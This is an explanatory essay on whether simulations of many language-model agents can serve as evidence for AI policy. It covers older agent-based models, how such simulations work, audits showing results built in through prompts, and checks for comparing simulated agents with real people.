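# Using simulated societies of language-model agents as evidence for AI policy

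## How a simulated society of language-model agents works and what it is asked to show

An agent society is a computer simulation in which many simulated people interact over time and a large language model writes what each of them does or says. A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of text and produces a plausible reply to the text it receives. Researchers give the model a description of a person and a situation, ask what that person does next, carry out the answer in the simulation, and repeat this for everyone in the population. They can then add a policy, such as a reporting duty for AI companies or a payment to workers who have lost jobs to AI, and compare the outcome with that of a run without the policy.

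It is disputed whether the comparison shows anything about real people. It helps to start with the older simulations, because the language model replaced only one part of them.

### Models with hand-written behaviour

Simulated societies of language-model agents derive from the agent-based model, a computer model in which many simulated actors follow rules and interact, so that group outcomes arise from individual behaviour. *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 2006) lists the usual features of these models: the actors differ from one another, no central authority directs them, they occupy a space or a network, they interact mostly with their neighbours, and they follow simple rules using limited information.

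*Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) describes one of the earliest simulated societies, run on a tabletop to see how much residential separation could come from individual choices alone. Schelling scattered 138 pieces of two kinds at random over a board of 208 squares. A piece counted as content if at least half of its neighbours, on the eight surrounding squares, were of its own kind. A discontented piece moved to the nearest vacant square that met this condition. Each move could make other pieces discontented, and they moved in turn until every piece was content. At the start, 43 pieces were discontented, and the average piece had about as many neighbours of the other kind as of its own. At the end, in one of the layouts Schelling reached, the share of neighbours of the same kind was five-sixths for one kind and four-fifths for the other, although the rule required only half.

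Schelling left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and he allowed that both might deserve attention ahead of his own subject. The board shows that a mild preference is enough to produce a segregated pattern. We need other evidence to tell whether mild preferences produced the pattern in an actual city.

Epstein and Axtell (1996), in *Growing Artificial Societies*, ran the method on a computer with a program called Sugarscape. Its agents, who differ in eyesight and metabolism, live on a landscape of sugar. Each looks around as far as it can, goes to the spot with the most sugar and eats it. Movement burns sugar, and an agent that runs out dies. The agents migrated when Epstein and Axtell added seasons, and a market formed when they added a second good and allowed trade. Wealth also ends up very unequal. In a textbook replication, Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality*,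 the median agent ends up with about 20 units of sugar and the richest with more than 150, though the textbook warns that calling this an explanation of real inequality would go too far. The work already had a policy aim, as part of the 2050 Project, in which three research institutes hoped to design policy actions for a sustainable world.

Epstein argues that each run of such a model is a deduction, which proves that the result follows from the rules and the initial state. This is true even when the model uses random draws, because the program generates them by a fixed procedure from a starting number, the seed. A model that generates the pattern of interest is therefore a candidate explanation of it, but it may be a poor one. Epstein's example is a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern by placing the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not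 how real ferns grow.

### What the language model replaced

In all these models, researchers had to encode by hand how an agent decides to cooperate, whom it talks to, what it remembers and how its preferences change, as Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. An opinion was typically a number, and a conversation was an equation that moved two numbers closer together or further apart. A language-model agent, by contrast, is a simulated actor whose decisions or messages are written by a large language model from a text description of the actor's situation. For example, the researcher describes a warehouse worker who has just read about layoffs, and the model writes the worker's reaction.

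This lets a simulation deal with things that are hard to turn into numbers, such as the wording of a public announcement. A run still works out the consequences of its assumptions, but many of those assumptions are now hidden in the language model's parameters. Anyone can inspect Schelling's rule, argue with it, and change "half" to "a third", but nobody can simply read the corresponding rule off the parameters. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, add that a model can respond differently to identical input, and that its answers tend to drift towards an "average persona" with less variety than real people show.

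Taillandier and colleagues also distinguish this use of language models from a more modest one, in which a researcher asks a language model to help code a conventional agent-based model. Others can still check the behavioural rules in that code, and the doubts about language models as stand-ins for people do not apply.

### One round, step by step

Ye and colleagues built a small agent society that serves as a good example. In it, one hundred agents on a social network discuss whether advanced AI systems should be regulated.

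Each agent has a persona, a text that describes the person the model is to act as. Here it contains a short biography and a position on a five-point scale, from strongly against regulation to strongly for it. Suppose one persona describes a schoolteacher who is strongly in favour. At the start of each round, the program randomly selects agents, each with a probability of 0.3, so about thirty get a turn. If the teacher is selected, the program assembles a text from the persona, context from the last two rounds, up to five posts by the teacher's direct contacts, and the permitted actions (post, repost, reply or do nothing).

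The language model receives this text and returns one action with a brief reason, in a fixed format that the program can read. The program then checks that the action is valid. For example, if the teacher replies to a post that was not in the feed, the program changes the reply to a new post or to no action. A valid reply goes onto the network, where the teacher's contacts may see it in the next round. The language model retains nothing between turns. The teacher's continuity comes from the text that the program stores and feeds back, so choices about how the memory works also shape the simulated person.

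Fifteen rounds make up one run, that is, one complete execution of the simulation from one random seed. A run involves roughly 450 decisions. At the end the program reduces all of them to a group statistic, in this case a measure of how far agents kept to their own camp (against, neutral or for):

r = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

The observed share is the proportion of replies and reposts that stayed within a camp. The expected share is what random mixing would give, allowing for how active each camp was. If 60 per cent of interactions stay within a camp and chance would give 40 per cent, r is (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.33. An r of zero means random mixing. Ye and colleagues got 0.247 with the settings just described, a moderate tendency to interact within camps. They ran each condition thirty times with different seeds and counted each run as one observation.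 Counting the hundred agents in a run as independent observations would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because the agents influence one another.

Ye and colleagues froze every agent's stance for the whole run so that they could study the structure of the conversation separately from changes of opinion. The choice is reasonable and they state it openly, but it means that the teacher would still be strongly in favour of AI regulation in round fifteen even after reading an excellent argument against it. The simulation therefore can't be used as evidence that debate about AI changes no minds, because its design ruled out any change of opinion.

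In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, by contrast, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) let agents' opinions change. At each of 2,500 steps, their program picked ten agents. Nine looked at a recent thread involving someone they followed, and the tenth either replied to a thread or, with a probability of one in three, started a new one. Every 250 steps, all the agents answered survey questions that measured their opinions. Both teams simulated a social network, but the first measured who talks to whom and the second measured what agents answer when asked, so a result on one measure does not carry over to the other.

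### A large system: AgentSociety

The best-known forerunner of these systems is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues presented in 2023. It had fewer than a hundred inhabitants, who could do things like organise a party. Many later systems adopted its agent design, which has separate components for profile, memory, reflection and action.

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to a city. The system, built largely at Tsinghua University in Beijing, simulated more than 10,000 agents and about 5 million interactions. Each agent has a fixed profile (name, age, gender, education, personality) and a status that changes (current needs, finances, relationships). Its memory has two linked streams, one for events and one for what the agent thought of them. The agent rates six emotions and its attitude to a given topic from 0 to 10. It acts to meet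 its needs, which are ranked from hunger up to self-fulfilment.

An agent's turn follows a five-step loop:

1. The agent assesses its current state and settles on an action, such as going to meet a friend.
2. The environment reports back whether the action worked. Bad weather may have stopped the journey.
3. The program writes the event, and the agent's reaction to it, into memory.
4. The language model updates the agent's emotions and attitudes in the light of what happened.
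5. Events that the agent did not choose, such as an incoming message, go through the same processing.

The language model does much less of the work than the phrase "10,000 language-model agents" suggests. Take the choice of where to go. The model may produce the intention to see people and the idea that a café would do, but a formula picks the café. The probability that an agent at place i chooses place j is

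P(i→j) = (S_j / D_ij^β) / Σ_k (S_k / D_ik^β)

where S is the attractiveness of a place, D is its distance, and β sets how strongly distance deters people. With β equal to 1, a café twice as attractive and twice as far away has the same chance as its rival. Geographers and transport planners used such formulas long before language models existed. Conventional traffic models move the cars, on road maps of real cities. In the economy, firms set wages and prices by rule, the government collects income tax, and a bank adjusts its interest rate by the Taylor rule, a standard formula from monetary economics. Piao and colleagues hand these tasks to fixed rules because language models are unreliable at calculation and may invent outcomes that the physical world would not allow. The formula for choosing places also saves computing cost.

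That division of labour seems sensible, but it affects how the results can be used. In AgentSociety, the language model influences how many hours an agent works and how much it spends, and the agent receives a wage from a firm. Piao and colleagues say that the system models neither unemployment nor bargaining between workers and employers. As described, it therefore could not show AI putting anyone out of work, however realistically its agents talk about their jobs. It has nevertheless been used for an experiment on universal basic income, one of the standard proposals for a world with less paid work.

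### Four exercises that go by the same name

People use "simulating the public with AI" to mean quite different things. Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would require employers to give six months' notice before replacing staff with AI.

An analyst could run a simulated survey by asking a language model to answer as each of a thousand personas whether they support the law, and counting the answers. The personas never interact, so they don't form a society, and the natural comparison is with a survey of real people. SimBench, a benchmark that Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues use, similarly compares the probability that a model gives to each answer of a multiple-choice question with the share of humans who chose that answer.

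In an agent society that stands for humans, the agents also interact. Simulated employees hear rumours, talk to colleagues and start looking for other work, while simulated managers watch what competing firms do. The result therefore depends on how the agents affect one another, and agents that answer surveys accurately may not affect one another as people would. Most difficulties in using simulations as evidence for AI policy arise with this kind of simulation.

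In other cases, the researcher wants to learn about the AI agents themselves. If employers use AI agents to screen applicants, and applicants use AI agents to apply, a researcher might put such agents together to see how the notice law affects their dealings. Moltbook, a social network whose members are language-model agents, is an example of such a population outside the laboratory. The researcher has to show that the agents in the test resemble those in use, with the same models, instructions and tools, rather than that they resemble humans. Readers can be misled if a finding about these agents is reported as a finding about people, so that "these AI agents cooperated" becomes "people would cooperate".

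Finally, the analyst could simply ask a language model what the law would do to employment. This produces a forecast without simulating a population or any interaction. Like an expert's opinion, the forecast should be judged by the forecaster's record. It may well be a better guide than an elaborate simulation, but a good forecasting record is not evidence that a simulated town behaves like a real one.

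Ye and colleagues draw similar boundaries. They also exclude teams of agents that divide a task such as programming, and simulations whose agents represent whole countries.

### How much a simulation is asked to show

People can use the same run to support very different claims. The claim level is how much someone claims from a simulation, and Ye and colleagues distinguish three: exploratory, mechanism and policy. An invented example shows the difference. In it, the agents play managers at AI companies who must decide whether to report serious incidents to a regulator.

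At the exploratory level, the simulation is a source of ideas. Some of the simulated managers start to log incidents as routine maintenance, and an official who reads the transcripts wonders whether the draft law allows that. The official can find out by reading the draft, so it does little harm if the simulated managers were unrealistic. Ye and colleagues still want some evidence that the pattern does not depend on a single prompt, seed or model.

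A mechanism claim is a claim about why something happened, for example that reporting collapsed because managers saw competitors stay silent without penalty, and that the length of the form had little effect. To support this claim, the researcher has to hide the competitors' behaviour from the managers, see whether reporting recovers, and then rule out incidental causes, such as how the program summarises the agents' memories.

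An example of a policy-level claim is that doubling the fine would raise reporting by a fifth among actual AI companies. It concerns a treatment effect, the change in an outcome that an intervention causes. For the simulation to support this claim, the mechanism and the size of the effect must be right, and the simulated managers must match real ones.

Schelling's board shows why this last step is so much harder. Mild preferences, organised exclusion and differences in income can all lead to a segregated map. A model of any one of these causes might match the map well, but the three models would imply different policies. Schelling noted that removing the economic differences might not undo a segregation that they had helped to create. Simulation studies most often offer agreement with an observed pattern as evidence, but that agreement alone cannot show which intervention would work. Mistakes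 also matter more here than in exploratory work, because a bad policy estimate can end up in a law. Ye and colleagues ask for the most support at this level because readers may take simulated effects for reliable predictions, and they would ask for even more where the stakes are high or the simulation gives its agents a lot of freedom.

Some researchers would limit these simulations to more modest uses. Taillandier and colleagues see practical value in using language-model agents in interactive simulations and in serious games, which people play to learn about or discuss a problem, but have doubts about using them to explain or predict. Ye and colleagues consider a still stricter proposal, to use such simulations only for generating hypotheses. They answer that researchers already use them to test policies, and that a claim that survives demanding tests deserves more weight than one that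 doesn't, even if it remains weaker than evidence from human subjects. Weighing claims this way looks more useful to officials, who will receive policy claims based on simulations even if methodologists object.

### Why policy makers are interested

Experiments on real populations are expensive and slow, and they often raise ethical objections. Piao and colleagues present simulation as a way to avoid these problems. Simulation does save time and money. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues completed each of their runs in 2 to 11 hours on a single graphics processor, and they estimate that a run with 1,024 agents covers about 75 hours of activity on a social network. An office with a handful of these processors could finish dozens of runs in a week.

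The third attraction may matter most for AI policy. A government cannot put a tenth of a region's clerical workers out of work to find out which form of support helps them. Rules for AI systems that do not exist yet also have no track record to study. In a simulation, a researcher can start the same town twice, once with the policy and once without it, and measure the difference in outcomes. Companies now sell this as a service. The difference shows the policy's effect on the agents, but concluding that people would respond the same way requires separate evidence.

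### The order of checks

An evaluator of such a result does best to start with the prompts, rules and parameters, because checking them requires no new data. The designer may have already fixed the outcome there, as with the frozen opinions about AI regulation, so that the simulation would have produced it regardless of the truth. The prompts, rules and parameters may also reveal the hypothesis, so the language model can recognise the experiment and reproduce the expected answer.

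If the result still stands after that reading, the evaluator compares single agents with a human anchor, a published measurement of how people behave in the same situation. Where the agents differ from people, a small human sample may let the evaluator estimate and remove the error. The evaluator then checks groups, because agents that answer like people individually may still persuade, copy or trust each other in ways that people do not. Next, the evaluator changes one feature of the simulation at a time, such as the wording of the personas or the choice of language model, and sees whether the result holds. Ye and colleagues would run this test earlier, arguing that an unstable finding is hardly worth comparing with reality. That makes sense for a team that can easily rerun the simulation, but an official who has only the finished study has to start with the documents.

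The simulation's results for a particular labour shock or AI rule are worth examining only after that. If there is a comparable past case, the evaluator can ask for a back-test, which starts the simulation from a past date and compares its output with what happened next.

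## Checking whether the result was built into the simulation

Suppose a ministry commissions a simulation of a rule that would make small AI developers pay for an outside safety audit. The simulated developers cut staff, several of them close, and the consultants conclude that the rule would do harm. An evaluator should ask whether the simulation could have produced a different result before comparing its developers with real ones. Usually the design makes one result more likely without guaranteeing it, and the evaluator has to judge how much more likely.

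### What a tilted simulation is worth

Probability theory gives a simple way to express the problem. Someone who is unsure whether the rule is harmful should update on the simulation's report as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(report of harm, if the rule is harmful) / P(report of harm, if it is not)

If an official thinks a rule is as likely to be harmful as not, and a simulation shows harm for 90 per cent of harmful rules and 80 per cent of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. A result showing harm then raises the official's estimate that the rule is harmful from 50 per cent to 53. If the simulation showed harm for only 20 per cent of harmless rules, the ratio would be 4.5 and the estimate would rise to 82 per cent. A consultant could truthfully advertise either simulation as detecting nine in ten harmful rules, even though the first raises four times as many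 false alarms on harmless rules.

Extra runs do little to help. Thirty runs with different random seeds show how much chance matters within one design, but they all share that design's bias. A result that contradicts the team's expectations is more informative and deserves some extra weight. If the first simulation shows no harm, the ratio is 0.1/0.2 and the official's probability of harm drops to 33 per cent.

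Nobody has a long enough record of agent societies and real policies to fill in these percentages for an actual product. The evaluator has to assess the false-alarm rate indirectly, by identifying where the designer's beliefs could have entered the simulation and testing whether they affected the result.

### Rules and parameters

In the example, suppose the program subtracts the audit fee from each developer's budget and closes any developer whose budget reaches zero. The agents may discuss the rule at length and convincingly, but if none of their decisions can raise income or cut costs, the closures depend only on the fee and the budget that the designer set.

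Published simulations have had the same problem in a less obvious form. EconAgent is a simulated economy in which a language model decides each month whether each household works and how much it spends. Its supporters often point out that it reproduces Okun's law, the regularity that output falls as unemployment rises. It also reproduces the Phillips curve, which links unemployment to inflation. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) rebuilt the market and checked whether households with no real behaviour would produce the same patterns. Okun's law still appeared, because it is an accounting identity in this economy, where fewer people working means less output. Only the Phillips curve tested the agents, because it depended on how strongly their willingness to work followed the state of the economy. Itkin traced it to the step in which the model reasons before it decides.

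Rules about who meets whom are even easier to overlook. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) compares language-model traders under different exchange rules, with the same supply and demand, and finds large differences in the outcome. In a simulation of incident reporting, managers can copy their competitors if they see the competitors' choices before making their own, but not if everyone decides at once. A finding that companies follow one another in not reporting incidents may therefore result as much from the order of decisions as from the managers.

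This complaint is older than language models. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) describe how social scientists became frustrated with agent-based models whose rules reflected little more than what seemed sensible to the modeller. Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to worsen the problem, because they are opaque and may exaggerate stereotypes of a group or repeat events from their training text instead of working out what would happen in the simulation.

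### Prompts and personas

A prompt can tell the agents to produce the finding. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a large audit of agent-society research, proposes testing for this by deleting the suspect sentence from the prompt. If the simulation can no longer run, the sentence was a necessary part of the setup, like an instruction to talk to one's neighbours. If the simulation still runs but the reported phenomenon would probably disappear, the sentence was leading the agents to the result.

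Personas are harder to judge, since people do differ and a population of identical helpful assistants would be no more neutral. The auditors judge a persona by whether it suits the research question. In a public goods game, where each player can pay into a common pot or keep the money, making most agents highly selfish would spoil a study of how people in general behave, but it is legitimate in a study of how selfish people behave. By that standard, the ministry's consultants may create managers who put growth ahead of safety and report how such managers respond to an audit rule. They may not report that managers in general resist audits unless they have evidence that most real managers put growth ahead of safety.

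### Which model, and which runs to report

The language model adds assumptions to the simulation that nobody wrote down. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tested nine models in the same prisoner's dilemma, a game in which exploiting a cooperative partner gives a higher payoff than cooperating. Each of 625 agents played repeatedly with its neighbours on a grid. The payoffs and network were identical, but the level of cooperation differed markedly between models and also changed in altered versions of the same models.

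The team then continued with the model whose average cooperation came closest to that of human players. They state this openly, and it is a reasonable way to choose. But because they selected the model for this match, the match no longer counts as a test of the model.

Selection does more damage when readers can't see it. Suppose a team builds ten versions of the better simulation above, which has a 20 per cent false-alarm rate, and reports harm if any version shows it. If the versions err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. At least one version would almost certainly show harm if the rule were truly harmful, too, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.12, and the official's estimate of the probability of harm falls back to 53 per cent. Real versions of one simulation tend to err together, which reduces the effect, but selection still weakens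 the evidence.

Researchers have plenty of room for such selection. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) revisits a much-cited 2023 study in which Argyle and colleagues had a language model fill in missing answers for respondents to an American election survey. Cummins repeated the exercise with 66 defensible combinations of model, settings, prompt style and background information, 53 of which gave usable output. The correlation between the simulated and the human pattern of associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, compared with 0.72 in the original study. A researcher who tried only one combination could have ended up either convinced by the method or dismissive of it. Cummins studied survey personas and warns against applying the figures to simulations of interacting agents. Those simulations involve further choices, such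 as the network, the memory and the order of turns.

### The PIMMUR audit

To see how common these faults are, the auditors searched four databases for papers published between December 2022 and May 2026 that simulated social behaviour with interacting language-model agents. They registered their plan in advance and included 576 studies from 350 papers. They judged each study by six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR.

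| Principle | What it requires | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or personality | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to one another, not to statistics that the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned across rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Prompts contain no cues towards the expected behaviour | 46.7% |
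| Unawareness | The model cannot work out the hypothesis from its instructions | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with data about real people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies, or 2.4 per cent, met all six principles, and 91.1 per cent clearly broke at least one. The rest disclosed too little to tell whether they met all six. The auditors calculated each compliance rate only from studies that disclosed enough to judge. They regard these rates as upper bounds because a team may withhold its prompts to hide a violation.

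The 91.1 per cent figure does not mean that nine results in ten were built in, because a study that never compared its outcome with human data fails on Realism even if its prompts were faultless. Minimal-Control and Unawareness are the principles that bear most directly on built-in results.

To assess Minimal-Control, six current language models read the prompts and flagged 50.6 per cent of them as steering the agents excessively. In their abstract, the auditors write that these constraints "pre-determined the outcome". That claim is stronger than their evidence, because the models only read the prompts and nobody reran the simulations to see what would change. The 50.6 per cent is also a rough estimate, since GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72 per cent of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27 per cent. On a sample of 33 simulations that humans had also judged, average agreement was 0.49 on a scale where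 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models tended to flag ordinary personality traits, which the human judges accepted as legitimate personas.

### Five experiments, run again

The auditors also reran five published experiments, first as designed and then with the suspect features removed.

The clearest case is a fake-news simulation by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in which agents discussed false stories and decided whether to believe them. The researchers wrote in the prompt that humans often show confirmation bias, and told the agents to "demonstrate a similar tendency". Removing that instruction reduced the share of agents who believed the story at the end from 56 to 33 per cent, and many agents now asked for independent verification first. This 23-point gap narrowed to 16 points when the auditors reworded the prompts.

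In the telephone game, fifteen agents pass a message down a line. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instructed the agents to relay it as accurately as possible, and the messages kept their meaning well. When the auditors removed that phrase, the meaning decayed faster. The auditors found no statistically significant difference between these agents and agents told to be inaccurate, but the p-value of 0.079 was close to the significance threshold, so it would be rash to treat the two groups as the same.

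Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) tested whether agents follow their peers by telling a single agent how many others had chosen each answer. The auditors replaced this tally with a conversation, so the agent had to work out its peers' opinions from what they wrote. Agents still switched to their peers' answer, but the odds of switching were about 1.5 times as high with the tally as with the conversation.

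Cisneros-Velarde (2024) examined social balance, a 1940s theory that friendships settle into stable patterns, such as two friends sharing an enemy. The original prompt listed who liked whom and asked each agent for its new opinion. With this prompt, 61 per cent of the groups of three ended up balanced, compared with 34 per cent when agents had to infer the relationships from conversation. The auditors attributed most of the difference to agents recognising the theory, and some agents in the original version did cite it by name in their reasoning. But the redesign also removed information agents would need to take sides, and it measured opinions differently, by scoring the sentiment of free text. Recognition is probably part of the explanation, but the experiment cannot show how large a part.

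The fifth result survived a change to the simulation. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) had found that a few agents in a growing social network collect a very large share of the friendships, as happens in many real networks. Their program gave each newcomer the number of friends everybody had. In the new version, newcomers chatted with every member and chose friends based on their impressions. The same lopsided pattern emerged, which makes the finding more credible.

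According to the audit's abstract, collective phenomena "often vanish or reverse", but the numbers are less dramatic. Three effects shrank considerably, accurate relaying of messages gave way to faster decay, and one pattern held. The auditors chose experiments that already broke one of the two key principles and had public code, so these five can't be used to estimate how much of the literature would fare as badly. The models they name in the reruns are old ones, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. The results are still sobering for an official, because one sentence in a prompt moved belief in fake news by 23 percentage points, more than most real policies could be expected to achieve.

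### When the model recognises the experiment

A language model can recognize an experiment even when the prompt contains no leading phrases, because its training text includes a great deal of social science. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) gave models the instructions from a published experiment on how conventions form and asked whether the setup resembled any known theory. Most models identified the type of game and the sensible move. Barrie and Törnberg argue that an observer could not distinguish agents that behave like people from agents that reproduce what their training text says about people.

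The PIMMUR auditors put a similar question to six current models for the studies in their sample. On average, the models correctly identified the experiment in 65.2 per cent of cases, but the rate varied widely by subject: about 95 per cent for bargaining games, 91 per cent for public goods and shared resources, 62 per cent for markets and only 8 per cent for crowd movement. Much of AI policy involves the kinds of subject that the models recognised most often. For example, a simulation in which AI companies decide whether to hold back for the sake of common safety is a relabelled public goods game.

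In the auditors' earlier pilot, older models such as GPT-4o had recognised 50.8 per cent. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. This is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, which they had selected differently, so the mix of experiments may account for some of the rise. Testing the newer models on the same 39 papers would settle this with little work.

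The effect of recognition on behaviour is less clear. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), whose experiment Barrie and Törnberg had criticised, answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that a model may recognise a game and still follow its instructions literally, though they admit that this is hard to test conclusively. *Bias Cascade* (2026) also starts from cases in which models understand how people would behave under given conditions but fail to reproduce the human outcome. It traces the failure to two gaps, one between what an agent believes and what it does, and the other between individual actions and the way they combine. Recognition is therefore a reason to distrust a simulation that produces the textbook result, but it does not prove that the model's prior knowledge caused that result.

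Hiding the purpose from the model can introduce errors too. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked a model whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at various prices, without mentioning that they were varying the price. They also surveyed about a thousand Americans. Demand among the people surveyed fell as the price rose, but simulated demand rose at first and then fell. A higher price also raised the model's estimates of what competing products cost and what the customer had paid last time, so the simulation was no longer varying the price alone. When the prompts stated that the price was random, and gave its range, the error shrank by between 1 per cent and more than 60 per cent, depending on the model.

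The same thing could easily happen in a policy simulation. If a prompt mentions a very heavy fine for concealing AI incidents, the model may infer that the industry is full of scandals, so the "heavy fine" and "light fine" conditions end up describing two different industries. Designers can largely follow both the advice to reveal the design and the advice to hide the hypothesis. Gui and Toubia disclosed how they had set the price, but not which answer they hoped for. They also changed the model's task from acting as a customer to predicting one, so part of the improvement may come from asking for a forecast. A prompt for a policy simulation can state what stays the same across conditions without revealing what the designer expects to find.

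### The objection that every model has assumptions

A designer accused of building in the result can fairly reply that every model rests on assumptions and would produce nothing without them. Schelling, for example, chose the preferences of the pieces on the board himself. The PIMMUR auditors accept this argument up to a point. They don't object to a study that programs a human trait into its agents to learn what follows from it, as evacuation simulations often do.

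A finding is more informative the further it goes beyond the simulation's assumptions. Schelling's board ended up far more segregated than any piece's preference required, which nobody could have seen from the rule alone. His conclusion was also conditional, stating that segregation would follow if people moved this way. A simulation that instructs simulated managers to conceal incidents and then reports concealment has only reproduced its assumption. Most simulations fall between these two cases, and their press releases tend to omit the condition stated in the technical appendix.

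Researchers can also test the assumption itself. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, do this with a method called RePair. They first adjust the simulated world, without the rule of interest, until the outcome can rise or fall. In a housing simulation, for example, some households must be willing to move, or no rule about neighbours could have any effect. They then write down a prediction, add one sentence describing the behaviour to every agent's profile, and compare the outcome with that of an otherwise identical world without the sentence. They test several wordings of the sentence. Of 23 such rules, 12 clearly had the predicted effect. Writing a behaviour into the prompt therefore does not guarantee the collective result, and showing this comparison answers the charge of circularity much better than only pointing out that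 all models assume something.

### Tests an evaluator can ask for

The simplest test replaces each agent's decision with a random choice among the permitted actions. If developers who choose at random go bankrupt as often as those run by a language model, the fee and the budget explain the bankruptcies. Gode and Sunder showed the value of this comparison in 1993 with "zero-intelligence" traders, who bid at random. Such traders are enough to make a market allocate goods efficiently, but according to later work summarised in *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026), they do not reproduce the extreme price swings of real markets. The test is therefore needed for each outcome that the report relies on. It is needed even when the simulation closely matches human data, because random choices can improve the match. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of their agents with random players,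 the simulation tracked changes in human cooperation more closely on both fixed networks. On one of them, the correlation between the round-to-round changes rose from 0.15 to 0.34.

The next step up is to replace the language model with a simple hand-written rule and leave everything else unchanged. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) sets up this comparison for Schelling's model, and *SocioVerse2* (2026) includes it for both Schelling's model and Sugarscape before turning to policy questions. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) runs rule-based agents in the same environment and with the same settings as its language-model agents. If a one-line rule produces the same policy effect, the official can set the language model aside and debate the rule. If the effect appears only with the language model, the team should be able to explain where it comes from. To find out, they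 could use Itkin's method of fitting a formula with a dozen or so parameters to a few hundred or a few thousand of the language model's decisions, which costs a few dollars. The formula is a good substitute for agents that all react to the same figure, such as the inflation rate, but a poor one for agents that react to their neighbours.

The commissioning office can keep expectations out of the prompts by having them written by someone who knows what situation will be simulated but not the hypothesis. The prompts for the policy and no-policy conditions should be identical except for the policy. Someone should then show the finished prompts to the model that will play the agents and ask it what the study is about. The PIMMUR paper did something similar for its reruns, using GPT-4o to screen out instructions that revealed the theory. It also advises against asking agents directly about what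 the study measures. If an agent has to state whether its opinion of a colleague is now positive or negative, it can guess the purpose of the study. Asking it to write about the colleague reveals less.

However, the auditors were not blind. They redesigned five experiments expecting the effects to weaken, and a team that believed in those effects might have chosen other redesigns. A rival team that expects the opposite result could test for this. It would get the same brief, data and budget but write its own prompts and pick its own model, and both teams would agree beforehand on the outcome measure. If both find harm, the designers' expectations are an unlikely explanation, although the two language models might share a bias. If each finds what it expected, the official learns before the rule becomes law that the false-alarm rate is high. This is the most expensive of these tests and, for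 any sizeable decision, probably the most informative.

Preregistration addresses selection by having the team file its hypothesis, outcome measure, prompts, models and number of runs before it produces the results. Cummins would also have the team list all the plausible configurations and split any human data, using one part to choose the configuration and the other to test it. A trial with 85 survey participants showed why the separate test is necessary. The best configuration reproduced a correlation almost perfectly in the first half of the sample (0.169, against 0.165 among the humans), but in the second half it gave −0.02 where the humans had 0.357. With 500 respondents and a different measure, the chosen configuration held up much better.

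Registering a study in advance is a weaker safeguard for simulations than for clinical trials, because a team can run the whole simulation privately and then register the result as a prediction. The registration should therefore include a condition the team could not have run beforehand, such as a set of personas or an audit fee that the ministry chooses only after the team registers.

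## Comparing simulated individuals with real people

A result that was not built into the simulation can still be wrong, because the simulated people may not behave like real ones. The evaluator's next step is to compare individual agents, before they interact, with data from real people. Most teams that offer simulations can cite some comparison of this kind, but simulated people can resemble real ones in several ways, and most of these are little help in predicting what a policy would do.

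### What a comparison can measure

Suppose a ministry has a simulation of workers who have lost their jobs to AI and a survey of real ones, and wants to know whether a grant would lead more of them to start retraining. It could compare averages, such as the share who plan to retrain. It could also compare the spread of answers, since a simulation in which everybody is mildly interested may have the right average but include nobody who is eager to retrain or refuses to. It could check whether older and younger workers differ as much in the simulation as in the survey. If each agent represents a particular person, it can also compare each agent's answers with that person's.

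That last comparison can be scored by accuracy or by correlation, and the two often give different results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A simulation that answers 3 for both and one that answers 3 and 5 are equally accurate, because each is one point off for each person. But only the second shows which person feels less in control, and a correlation would pick up that difference.

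All of these comparisons measure statistical realism, that is, how closely simulated answers resemble the answers real people give under the same condition. A treatment effect is a difference between two conditions, and a simulation can do well on one and badly on the other. Here are some invented figures for the share of workers who start retraining:

| | Without the grant | With the grant | Effect of the grant |
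|---|---|---|---|
| Real workers | 20% | 23% | 3 points |
| Simulation A | 40% | 43% | 3 points |
| Simulation B | 20% | 29% | 9 points |

Simulation A is 20 points out in both conditions and gets the effect exactly right, because

error in the effect = error with the policy − error without it

and its two errors cancel. Simulation B is far more realistic but triples the effect. The ministry's survey describes a world without the grant, so if the ministry chose between the simulations before adopting the policy, it would choose B.

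Some policy questions are about a level, such as how many people currently support a ban on facial recognition, and a government asking one can reasonably judge a simulation by its realism. But whether to adopt a grant, a fine or a reporting duty nearly always depends on the difference it would make.

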